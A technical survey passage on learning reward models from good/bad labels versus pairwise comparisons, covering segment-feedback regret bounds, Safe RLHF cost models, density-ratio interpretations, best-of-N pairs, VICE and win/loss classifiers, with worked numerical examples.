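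The right objective depends on what the label means. If all that matters is whether the clothes are folded, the policy should maximize the chance of success. If "good" is a rough report on something that comes in degrees, such as how clean the table is, the policy should maximize the return, and the label is only evidence about that return.

The two objectives have the same optimal policy if the chance of a "good" increases linearly with the return. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses such labels in a proof, where each label is either 0 or H and its average for a given trajectory equals the return. If H = 4, the robot's three outcomes are "good" with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Differences in probability, rather than in logit, are then proportional to differences in return. The logit for a toppled stack is minus infinity,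 so a robot that used the logit as its reward would never risk stacking. The advice to use the logit therefore depends on the chance of a "good" being a logistic function of the return.

### Labels for parts of an episode

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) keep the logistic label but aim to maximize expected return. They divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments. Each segment gets a thumbs-up with probability σ(return of the segment), so the threshold is a return of 0. For example, an annotator watching a self-driving car might judge how it crossed an intersection and then how it parked.

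The algorithm fits a reward for each state and action to all the labels so far. It adds random noise to these rewards, with more noise where the labels provide less information, and follows the policy that is optimal for the noisy rewards. Because the aim is to maximize expected return, standard planning methods can find that policy efficiently, and the regret still grows only like √K over K episodes.

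The number of segments makes a huge difference. The upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. For any small positive number ε, there are problems in which the regret after enough episodes is at least proportional to

exp((1/2 − ε) × H·r_max/m) × √(number of states × number of actions × m × K)

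So the exponential cost comes from the labels, and a better algorithm can't remove it.

For example, suppose good driving has a return of 10 over an episode, and slightly worse driving has a return of 9. With one label per episode, the good driving gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and the worse driving 99.988%, so it takes more than 10,000 episodes to tell them apart. If each episode is instead split into ten segments with one label each, the return per segment is 1 for the good driving and 0.9 for the worse driving, and the chances of a thumbs-up are 73.1% and 71.1%. About 50 episodes are then enough to tell them apart.

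In experiments, Du and colleagues divided 100-step episodes into between 1 and 100 segments and found that regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. They also studied annotators who report a noisy total of the rewards in each segment instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With these numerical reports, the number of segments hardly affected regret. The exponential increase in regret therefore comes from reducing a large return to a yes or no.

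*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to problems with too many states to list. It describes each state and action by d features and proves a lower bound proportional to exp(H·r_max/2m) × d√(Km), without the ε. It also lets the algorithm choose where to divide each trajectory after seeing it. Equal segments gave the best regret bound, although a sharper analysis might find a benefit in unequal ones.

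These results assume that the threshold stays at 0 even as the agent improves. If annotators raised their threshold to 9.5, the two drivers would get a thumbs-up 62% and 38% of the time, and one label per episode would be quite informative. So the rising standards that Knox and Stone suspected could be useful, if the learner knows the threshold.

Comparisons can also be uninformative when one response is far better than the other, because the better one wins almost every time. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by periodically updating the policy that supplies the opposing response, so that its quality keeps up. The number of comparisons needed then grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the range of rewards.

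### What a zero point is for

Unlike comparisons, labels provide a zero point, where annotators are equally likely to say good or bad. The zero point doesn't affect which response is best, but it matters when a system has to decide whether a response is acceptable.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use it to limit harmful responses. Their annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost. For a pair of responses, its loss is

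loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two responses, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for the unsafe response and 0.31 for the safe one. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.05 but raises the safe response's cost to 4 and its label term to 4.02. The comparison term depends only on the gap between the costs, so the labels have to determine where zero is.

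Dai and colleagues justify the loss with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A safety label is then a Bradley-Terry comparison with this response, as in the threshold model. Adding the label and comparison terms also assumes that labels and comparisons are equally noisy. If they aren't, a single cost model can't fit both exactly.

During training, the language model maximises its helpfulness reward subject to a limit on cost. Ideally every response would have a cost of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin d:

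average cost + d ≤ 0

A penalty weight rises when the model breaks the limit and falls when the model meets it. Adding a constant to every cost would now change the optimal policy, because it would change which policies meet the limit. A limit on the average cost also allows some unsafe responses. With d = 0, one response with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1 meet the limit, although one of the four is unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average limit.

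After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also tried using the logit of a safety classifier as the cost, without the comparisons, and harmlessness improved much less. Under the ideal threshold model, the classifier alone would have been enough. A plausible explanation is that annotators were fairly consistent about what was unsafe, so their labels carried little information about how unsafe a response was. This was one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it is only modest evidence about labels in general.

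A zero point also lets a system reject every option. Best-of-N sampling returns a response even if all N are bad. Rho and Lee therefore let annotators reject all the responses they see. In their model, the annotator chooses response i with probability

exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

where R_i is the response's value minus the threshold for that prompt. The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything. With only one response, the formula reduces to σ(R_i), the threshold model for labels. With two responses, and counting only the cases where the annotator picks one of them, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. If two notes declining the wedding invitation have scores of 1 and 0, annotators pick the first 58% of the time, pick the second 21% of the time and reject both 21% of the time.

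Rho and Lee generate responses in small batches and stop when one scores above a chosen threshold. If none does, the system can pass the request to a person. In their experiments, this method accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-N.

Developers sometimes shift the zero by accident when they balance a dataset to have equal numbers of good and bad labels. If only 10% of the original labels were good, balancing multiplies the odds of "good" by 9 and adds log 9 = 2.2 to every logit. A response that 20% of annotators would accept then appears to have a 69% chance of acceptance. The differences between logits stay the same, so the shift does no harm when the system only has to pick the best response. Rho and Lee warn against such rebalancing because it makes the zero meaningless as a test of acceptability. A developer who knows the original proportions can correct the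 logits by subtracting 2.2.

Even when the zero point of the logits is correct, it corresponds to the annotators' threshold, which need not be a return of zero. Suppose an annotator labels each segment of a long cleaning job, every segment has a return of 0.5, and the threshold is 1. Each segment then has a logit of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the robot can end the job early, continuing gives a higher true return, but a robot trained on the sum of the logits would stop as soon as it could.

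## Pairs drawn from a good pool and a bad pool

When people label trajectories good or bad, they sort them into two pools. A developer can train a classifier to tell the pools apart, or pair each good trajectory with a bad one and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if someone had compared the two and preferred the good one. If the developer draws the two trajectories in each pair independently, both methods learn the same reward up to a constant, however people chose the labels.

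Let p+(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ in the good pool and p−(τ) its probability in the bad pool. Someone draws one trajectory from each pool and shows us the two, a and b, without saying which is which. Either a is the good one, with probability p+(a)p−(b), or b is, with probability p+(b)p−(a). So

P(a is the good one) = p+(a)p−(b) / (p+(a)p−(b) + p+(b)p−(a))

Dividing the top and bottom by p+(a)p−(b) turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula:

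P(a is the good one) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s(τ) = log(p+(τ)/p−(τ))

With enough pairs, the learned score is therefore s plus a constant. The quantity inside the logarithm is a density ratio, which measures how much more common a trajectory is in the good pool than in the bad one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They also prove that, conversely, any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model could have come from independent draws from some good pool and some bad pool.

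Now train a classifier on n+ trajectories from the good pool and n− from the bad one. On average, τ appears n+p+(τ) times with a good label and n−p−(τ) times with a bad one. The ideal classifier outputs the good share of these appearances, and its logit is

s(τ) + log(n+/n−)

Here is an example with invented pools, in which the bad pool is three times as large as the good one:

| Wipe | Share of good pool | Share of bad pool | s | Classifier's logit |
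|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless | 60% | 10% | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Passable | 30% | 30% | 0 | −1.10 |
| Toppled cup | 10% | 60% | −1.79 | −2.89 |

A pair has a spotless wipe from the good pool and a passable one from the bad pool in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of all draws, and the reverse in 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The spotless wipe is therefore the good one in 86% of pairs that contain one of each, which matches σ(1.79). The classifier's logits are all 1.10 lower than s, because log(1/3) = −1.10. Since the two rewards differ only by a constant, they have the same optimal policy, even if each prompt has its own two pools and so its own constant.

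Pukdee and colleagues note that the same ratio appears in noise-contrastive estimation, a 2010 method that learns a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise.

The draws have to be independent. Suppose every bad note declining the wedding invitation has between 1 and 10 typos, with each number equally likely, and an editor makes the good note in each pair by correcting one typo in the bad one. The pairwise model learns that fewer typos are better. But notes with 1 to 9 typos are equally common in both pools, so a classifier of single notes gives a note with 2 typos the same score as a note with 8. Pukdee and colleagues give edited pairs as an example of data for which the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. If no score fits all the pairs, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. The winner and loser of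 a single human comparison aren't independent draws either.

### When the ratio equals the return

So far, s describes only how the pools differ. To connect it to the true return R, suppose all the trajectories come from one source, which produces τ with probability m(τ). Suppose also that annotators label them according to the threshold model, P(good) = σ(R − c). Then τ appears in the good pool in proportion to m(τ)σ(R − c) and in the bad pool in proportion to m(τ)(1 − σ(R − c)). When we divide the good pool's probability of τ by the bad pool's, m(τ) cancels and leaves e^(R − c) times a factor that is the same for every trajectory, so the logarithm of the ratio is R plus a constant.

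Pairing can also remove the threshold. Suppose an annotator labels a and b separately, and we keep the pair only if exactly one of them gets a "good". The odds of a "good" are e^(R(a) − c) for a and e^(R(b) − c) for b. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a is the good one, e^(R(a) − R(b)), and c has disappeared:

P(a good and b bad, given exactly one is good) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

Take a return of 3 for a and 1 for b, with a moderate threshold and a strict one:

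| | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a gets a "good" | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| b gets a "good" | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| a good, b bad | 0.440 | 0.256 |
| a bad, b good | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Share of kept pairs in which a is good | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The strict annotator rejects most wipes of both kinds, but the share in the last row stays at σ(2) = 0.881. The amount of usable data falls, because half of the pairs have exactly one good label with c = 1 and only 29% do with c = 4.

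Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, show that keeping only the pairs with different labels is equivalent to drawing one trajectory from each pool. This holds only when there is a single pair of pools. If the threshold for a good label varies, the developer has to draw both trajectories from a set labeled with the same threshold, such as responses to one prompt labeled by one annotator.

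Taking both labels in a pair from the same annotator corrects the distorted gaps that came from mixing equal numbers of lenient annotators (threshold 0) and strict ones (threshold 6). a then wins 88% of the kept pairs in each group, and nobody has to estimate thresholds. If the labels come from randomly chosen annotators, the distortion returns and a wins only 63%. In the worst case, where a strict annotator labels a and a lenient one labels b, a wins 2% of the kept pairs, although it is the better wipe.

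Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have long used the same cancellation. In Georg Rasch's 1960 model, a student answers a question correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty). If a student gets exactly one of two questions right, the probability that it was the first is σ(difficulty of the second − difficulty of the first), whatever the student's ability. This lets conditional estimation find the questions' difficulties without first estimating the students' abilities. Here, annotators correspond to students, trajectories to questions, and "good" labels to correct answers. A lenient annotator is like an able student, and a trajectory with a high return is like an easy question.

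Pairing within annotators can also discard information about the size of the gaps between rewards. If annotators have different thresholds but make no mistakes, each annotator's pairs reveal only the order of the rewards, whereas the overall share of "good" labels also reflects the gaps.

Pairing also doesn't correct a curve with the wrong shape. For any kind of label, the ideal pairwise score is the logit of P(good) plus a constant, so any distortion from careless answers remains. Pairs made from labels therefore can't always replace real comparisons.

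### Does a good classifier also rank well?

In bipartite ranking, a closely related problem, the aim is to score good examples higher than bad ones. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) defines the ranking error as the probability that a random good example scores lower than a random bad one, with ties broken at random. One minus this error is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of classifier quality.

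A score can have a low ranking error without matching the return. According to *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, any strictly increasing transformation of P(good) is an optimal ranking score. Under the threshold model, R and σ(R − c) therefore have the same AUC. They can still lead to different decisions about stacking the cups, because they differ in the gaps between scores, which AUC doesn't measure.

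With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, what training learns depends on the loss:

| What training minimises | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| Share of labels predicted wrongly | Any score that is positive when P(good) > 0.5 and negative when P(good) < 0.5 |
| Share of good-bad pairs ranked wrongly | Any order-preserving transformation of P(good) |
| Cross-entropy on single labels | The logit of P(good) |
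| Cross-entropy on good-bad pairs | The logit of P(good), plus any constant |
| Exponential loss on single labels | Half the logit of P(good) |
| Exponential loss on good-bad pairs | Half the logit of P(good), plus any constant |

The exponential loss for a score f is e^(−f) on a good example and e^f on a bad one. Halving the logit changes the optimal policy only when there is a KL penalty, where it has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient β.

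A classifier that predicts labels accurately may still be useless for ranking. If every wipe has more than a 50% chance of a "good" label, a classifier that calls them all good makes as few mistakes as possible but can't rank any of them. Accurate probability estimates do give a good ranking. Menon and Williamson explain that misordering two examples adds to the ranking error in proportion to the difference between their true chances of a "good" label. A classifier whose probabilities are nearly right can misorder only examples whose chances are close, so it can't have a large excess ranking error. Ertekin and Rudin (2011), in *On Equivalence Relationships Between Classification and Ranking Algorithms*, report that Kotlowski and colleagues (2011) proved bounds of this kind. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) relates excess ranking error to excess logistic and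 exponential loss.

A ranking has no zero point, and the gaps between its scores may be wrong, so converting it to probabilities takes an extra step. A developer can group trajectories with similar scores and calculate the share of good labels in each group. If the ranking is optimal, this recovers P(good), and taking the logit then gives the same reward as the classifier. Menon and Williamson credit Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013) with formally establishing how bipartite ranking relates to older learning problems.

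All of this concerns ideal scores. A real model may be too simple to represent them, and then classification and ranking can favour different compromises. Ertekin and Rudin prove that for the exponential loss they don't, as long as the score is a weighted sum of features plus an intercept and a best set of weights exists. For a given set of weights, let S+ be the sum of e^(−f) over the good examples and S− the sum of e^f over the bad ones. AdaBoost, a widely used classification algorithm, minimises

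S+ + S−

Its ranking counterpart, RankBoost, adds up e^(−(f(good) − f(bad))) over all good-bad pairs. Because the exponential of a difference splits into two factors, this sum equals

S+ × S−

Adding an intercept b changes the classification loss to S+e^(−b) + S−e^b but leaves the ranking loss unchanged. With the best intercept, the two terms are equal and the classification loss is 2√(S+S−). So the weights that minimise one loss also minimise the other.

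In the other direction, RankBoost's weights also minimise the classification loss when combined with the intercept b = ½ log(S+/S−). Counting each bad example C times multiplies the minimum of this loss over b by √C, so the best weights stay the same. Similarly, in the ideal classifier, the sizes of the pools affect only the constant.

The equivalence also saves time, because 1,000 good and 1,000 bad examples make a million pairs. In a letter-recognition task with 5,000 training examples, AdaBoost took about 0.1 seconds to come within 0.05% of the lowest ranking loss, and RankBoost took about 29 seconds.

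However, reward models and good/bad classifiers normally use cross-entropy, and log(1 + e^(−z)) doesn't split into factors in this way. Ertekin and Rudin compared logistic regression with its pairwise version on four datasets. Logistic regression did not reach the pairwise version's ranking loss, even after many more iterations than in their other experiments. This evidence is experimental and comes from small models with at most 15 features. It doesn't contradict the derivation at the start, which assumes a model flexible enough to represent s. But it does mean a simple reward model can learn different weights from single labels than from pairs, even when the pairs are built from the same labels.

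### Pools from different sources

The ratio equals the return only if both pools come from the same source before labeling. Developers often break this condition. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites one study that compared responses from language models of different capacities and another that used different prompts to produce the chosen and rejected responses.

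Suppose a developer puts notes written by people in the good pool and notes written by a language model in the bad pool. The score is now the log of how much more likely a person is to write a given note than the model is, and the return appears nowhere in the formula. If 30% of the human notes contain a typo, only 1% of the model's notes do, and the notes are otherwise alike, then a typo raises the score:

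with a typo: log(0.30/0.01) = 3.40

without a typo: log(0.70/0.99) = −0.35

With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing a typo by about 42. If the human notes are also more tactful, the score rewards tact too, but nothing in the data separates tact from typos. The classifier and the pairwise model learn the same score here, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

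A good fit isn't evidence either. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can guarantee that the Bradley-Terry model fits by drawing good and bad responses from separate generators. That guarantee covers only the form of the preferences and would also hold for the typo reward.

Pools from different sources do give the return in one case. Pukdee and colleagues show how to design pools for any target score R by choosing a bad pool and making each response e^R times as common in the good pool. R includes the constant that makes the good pool's probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the KL-penalised optimal policy with β = 1 and the bad pool as the reference. So if the good pool came from a language model already trained optimally on R, and the bad pool came from its reference model, the log of the ratio would recover R. Methods that train a language model directly on density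 ratios rely on the same formula.

### Best-of-N responses against ordinary ones

Developers can also make a good pool by selection. They generate N responses, keep the best as the good example, and use another as the bad one. Pukdee and colleagues work out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the judge always identifies the best response and there are no ties.

The simplest case pairs the best of N with a fresh, independent response from the same model. The learned score is then the log of how much more common a response is among winners than among ordinary responses. A better response always has a higher ratio, so the score keeps the true order. But the gaps depend on how unusual a response is, and not on how much better it is. Let F be the share of ordinary responses that are no better than a given one. To win, a response has to beat N − 1 others, so if individual responses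 are rare, the score is approximately

(N − 1) log F + constant

With N = 4, moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds 1.76, but going from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.29.

To see how this affects a decision, suppose a robot's ordinary attempts at the table have three equally common outcomes:

| Outcome | Return | Ordinary attempts | Best of 4 | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 0 | 33.3% | 1.2% | −3.30 |
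| The robot wipes around the cups | 1 | 33.3% | 18.5% | −0.59 |
| The stack holds | 3 | 33.3% | 80.2% | 0.88 |

The second gap in return is twice the first, but the corresponding gaps in the log ratio are 1.47 and 2.71. With the log ratio as the reward, stacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 65% of the time, compared with the 33% threshold from the actual returns. The log-ratio gaps and the 65% threshold would be the same if a successful stack had a return of 30, because the judge reports only which attempt was best.

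In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch of N as the chosen one, and is either picked at random from the others or the worst of them. The two responses are then no longer independent. Because the better one always wins, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the gaps would grow towards infinity if scores were unlimited. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those from independent draws as N increases. Their bound on the difference shrinks like 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random and exponentially when it is the worst.

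A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. It also concentrates the good examples near the top, so the data contain less information about the middle of the range. In an experiment with artificial data, a larger N gave more accurate rankings when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and responses from an 8-billion-parameter language model, the advantage of a large N shrank as the number of pairs grew but never reversed. In that experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2 but required twice as many generated responses.

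The reward also depends on which ordinary responses are used. The gap in reward between two responses grows with the share of ordinary responses that fall between them, so adding mediocre responses pushes harmful and acceptable ones further apart. In a test on safety data, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy most clearly by generating more low-scoring responses, while generating more high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. These experiments measured only whether the reward model ranked responses correctly, so they don't show how the gaps changed.

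### Negatives from the agent's own behaviour

Some robot-learning systems start with only examples of success. For example, a person supplies pictures of a clean table, and a classifier learns to tell them from pictures of other states. The developer still has to decide what goes in the bad pool.

One option is to fill the bad pool with the results of random behaviour, but the ratio then depends on what that behaviour produces. Suppose 80% of the success pictures show the cups in a stack and 20% show them on a shelf, while random behaviour leaves them in a stack 4% of the time and on the shelf 0.1% of the time. The stack gets a score of log(0.8/0.04) = 3.0, and the shelf gets log(0.2/0.001) = 5.3. A robot trained on this reward would prefer the shelf, only because random behaviour rarely puts the cups there. The robot may also find states unlike anything in either pool that the classifier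 wrongly accepts.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, instead keep updating the bad pool with the robot's current behaviour. Their method, VICE, repeats the following steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy.
2. A classifier D learns to distinguish the success examples from what the robot just did.
3. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is the classifier's logit.

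If the robot fools the classifier, that behaviour goes into the bad pool in the next round. The classifier has the form D = p/(p + π), where p is a learned model of success and π is the probability that the current policy gives to an action. The reward is therefore log p − log π, a log density ratio with the robot's own behaviour in the denominator.

This makes the reward fall as the robot improves. In a simplified task where every success example shows the same clean table, the ideal reward for producing that table is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 when the robot succeeds 1% of the time. It drops to 0.7 when the robot succeeds half the time and to 0 when it always succeeds. The table is just as clean in all three cases, so a person comparing two successful attempts would call them equally good.

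Although the reward changes, the goal stays the same. Fu and colleagues show that, with a suitable training objective, maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy's behaviour and the learned model of success. In the example with the cups, the best policy under this objective stacks them 80% of the time and puts them on the shelf 20% of the time. It copies the mix in the success examples even if one arrangement has a higher return, whereas a policy that maximised the return would always choose that arrangement.

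In three simulated tasks, policies trained with VICE ended closer to the goal than policies trained with a fixed classifier that used random behaviour as its bad pool. The fixed classifier did worst when a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. The robot ended an average of 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the goal, depending on whether the objective was to be at the goal at every step or to reach it at least once. With VICE, it ended about 0.6 metres away in both cases. A reward of 1 for being in the goal region and 0 elsewhere left the robot 1.0 to 1.6 metres away, but in a maze that reward did better than VICE. Each result is an average of only five runs.

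So a density ratio can be a useful training signal without being an estimate of the return, but reusing it is risky. When the policy matches the success examples, the ideal classifier gives every state the policy visits a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0. A developer who saved that classifier to train a second robot would get almost no training signal from it. It would be better to save p, the part of VICE's classifier that doesn't include the first robot's policy.

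## Splitting comparisons into winners and losers

A dataset of comparisons already contains a good pool and a bad pool, namely the responses that won and the responses that lost. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on these two pools:

1. Discard the pairing, so that each comparison becomes two separate examples.
2. Label every winner 1 and every loser 0.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from one prompt and one response, and use its logit as the reward.

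The new method is appealing partly because it works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees. A Bradley-Terry model has to score both responses with the same weights and train on the difference, which limited the choice to neural networks in the paper's experiments.

When a developer draws good and bad responses independently, the classifier and the Bradley-Terry model learn the same reward up to a constant. But the winner and loser of a single comparison aren't independent, and the two methods learn different rewards from such pairs.

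### What the classifier learns

Call the other response in a comparison the opponent. If a response takes part in many comparisons, the share of its labels that are 1 is its win rate. An ideal classifier outputs this share, so its logit is

s(i) = logit of the average of σ(R(i) − R(j)) over i's opponents j

Suppose there are only two notes declining the wedding invitation, one warm and one curt, and annotators prefer the warm one in 80% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry learns a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. In the classifier's training data, the warm note wins 80% of the time and the curt note 20%, so their logits are 1.386 and −1.386, a gap of 2.773. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the warm note 80% of the time under the Bradley-Terry reward and 94% of the time under the classifier's.

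The result of Pukdee and colleagues on independent pools explains the doubling. Discarding the pairing has the same effect as pairing winners with losers at random. The winners are 80% a and the losers are 80% b, so a would beat b in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the random pairs and lose to it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The rest would pair a note with itself. So a would win 94% of the pairs that contain both notes, and Bradley-Terry would learn the classifier's gap of 2.773.

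The gap doesn't always double. The example below uses three responses, with returns of 0, 1 and 3. In the first version, each response is compared equally often with the other two. In the second, each is compared equally often with responses of all three returns, so some comparisons are between equally good responses.

| Return | Win rate against the other two | Logit | Win rate against all three | Logit |
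|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | −1.67 | 27.2% | −0.98 |
| 1 | 42.5% | −0.30 | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 2.40 | 77.8% | 1.25 |

The true gaps are 1 and 2. The classifier's gaps are too large in the first version (1.37 and 2.70) and too small in the second (0.78 and 1.45), but their order is right in both.

The first version stretches the gaps because better responses face weaker opponents: the best one meets returns of 0 and 1, while the worst meets 1 and 3. In a large pool this effect disappears, since all responses meet nearly the same opponents. The gaps can then only shrink. If P is a response's win rate, the slope of the logit against the return is

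(P − average of σ²) / (P − P²)

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the slope is at most 1. It equals 1 only if all the opponents are equally good.

### Why the opponents matter

The formula for s(i) is the threshold model with the opponent's return as the threshold. If every opponent has the same return, the gaps are exactly right. If opponents' returns differ, the threshold changes from one comparison to the next. The classifier doesn't account for this because, unlike Bradley-Terry, it isn't given the opponent in each comparison.

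A varied pool can therefore cause the same distortion as a mixture of lenient and strict annotators. Suppose nearly all the recorded table-wipes have a return of 0 or 6, in equal numbers, and annotators compare random pairs. Wipes with returns of 0, 1 and 3 then get the same logits as they did from annotators with thresholds of 0 and 6, so a robot that maximises this reward is again too cautious about stacking the cups. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons would recover the true gaps between returns.

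The order is safe as long as all responses draw their opponents from the same pool. A higher return raises the chance of beating each opponent, so it also raises the average. With different pools, the order can reverse. Suppose a response with a return of 2 always meets one with a return of 4, and a response with a return of 0 always meets one with a return of −2:

| Return | Opponent's return | Win rate | Classifier's logit |
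|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12% | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 2 |

The classifier scores the worse response 4 points higher because that response was compared with weaker ones. Similarly, a chess player in a beginners' league can win a larger share of games than a better player in the top league.

Bradley-Terry can't rank these two responses either, because no chain of comparisons connects them. A few direct comparisons would be enough for it to rank them correctly, but the classifier would need many more. Even if one in ten of each response's comparisons were against the other, the better response would win only 20% of its comparisons overall and the worse one 80%.

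This reversal matters only when the two responses answer the same prompt, because the policy never chooses between responses to different prompts. This can happen, for example, if a developer compares a strong model's responses only with each other and a weak model's responses only with each other.

Sun and colleagues relate the classifier to the Bradley-Terry reward with a bound. If all responses share a pool of opponents, then

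s(i) ≥ R(i) − C

where C is the logarithm of the average of e^R over the pool. The bound can be very loose. In the pool of wipes with returns of 0 and 6, C is 5.31, so the bound puts the score of a wipe with a return of 0 at −5.31 or higher, and the actual score is −1.09. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that the classifier's logits preserve the order of the rewards. The bound alone doesn't imply this, because it sets no upper limit on the score of a bad response. The conclusion holds only because of the shared pool.

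### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend the classifier by arguing that a reward model doesn't need to predict the probability of each choice. It only needs what they call order consistency, which means that for any two responses a and b with different returns,

(R̂(a) − R̂(b)) × (R(a) − R(b)) > 0

The learned reward R̂ is then an order-preserving transformation of R.

R is unknown, so they can't check this directly. Instead, they measure how often the model's order agrees with the annotators', assuming that annotators are more likely to be right when the difference in return is larger. Bradley-Terry is a special case of this assumption.

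Predicting a comparison correctly means predicting that the winner wins and that the loser loses. The chance of getting at least one of these wrong is at most the sum of the two error rates, so a classifier that labels single responses accurately also orders pairs accurately. Bradley-Terry makes the two predictions opposite by construction, but the classifier has to learn this from the data and may label both responses in a pair as winners.

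They also prove that close agreement with the annotators implies the correct order, but the guarantee is weak when annotators make mistakes. If a model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, with ε below 0.15, it correctly orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of the pairs, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators aren't reliable enough. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking disagrees with 5% of them, and the best choice of δ and ε guarantees the right order for only about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The shared-pool argument is a much better reason to trust the classifier's order, although it assumes plenty of data and a flexible model.

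Sun and colleagues say that putting responses in the right order is enough for sampling-based optimisation, such as best-of-N, and for contextual bandits. A contextual bandit is a task with one decision per episode, in which the system sees a prompt, chooses a response and receives a reward. The claim is correct for best-of-N. It is also correct for a bandit policy that always chooses the response with the highest expected reward, if the scores rank responses correctly by expected reward.

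Training a language model with a KL penalty is also a one-decision task, but there a reward that ranks responses correctly can still lead to the wrong policy. In the example with two notes, both rewards rank a first but have different optimal policies. With three responses whose returns are 0, 1 and 3, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy for the true returns gives the best response 84% of the probability. The optimal policy for the classifier's reward gives it 92% if each response is compared only with the other two, and 75% if it can also be compared with itself.

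Changing β can correct much of this for a single prompt. In the 92% case, raising β to about 1.36 brings all three probabilities to within 0.2 percentage points of the correct ones. In the example with two notes, though, the right value is 2. All prompts share one β, but the stretch depends on how varied the opponents are, which differs from prompt to prompt.

Random outcomes are a problem even in best-of-N-style selection if annotators see only one outcome of each action. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, gives the example of a policy that scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. In about 70% of comparisons, it beats a steadier policy that averages 0.85. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the policy with the lower average first, and more data only increases confidence in that ranking. A win/loss classifier would make the same mistake, because it also uses only how often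 a policy wins, not by how much. Scoring whole trajectories, including their outcomes, avoids this error, but the gaps between scores then determine which risks are worth taking.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses with the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and a fine-tuned version of each. The main experiments used two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

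The researchers used existing reward models, which they call golden reward models, in place of human annotators. When two responses differed by Δ in golden reward, the simulated annotator chose the better one with probability σ(kΔ). Raising k from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%, a range they consider realistic for people.

The learned reward models were small, and each scored a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response computed by Gemma 2B. The Bradley-Terry model was a three-layer neural network. One classifier used the same kind of network, and another used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. For each test prompt, the reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the reported result was the improvement in golden reward.

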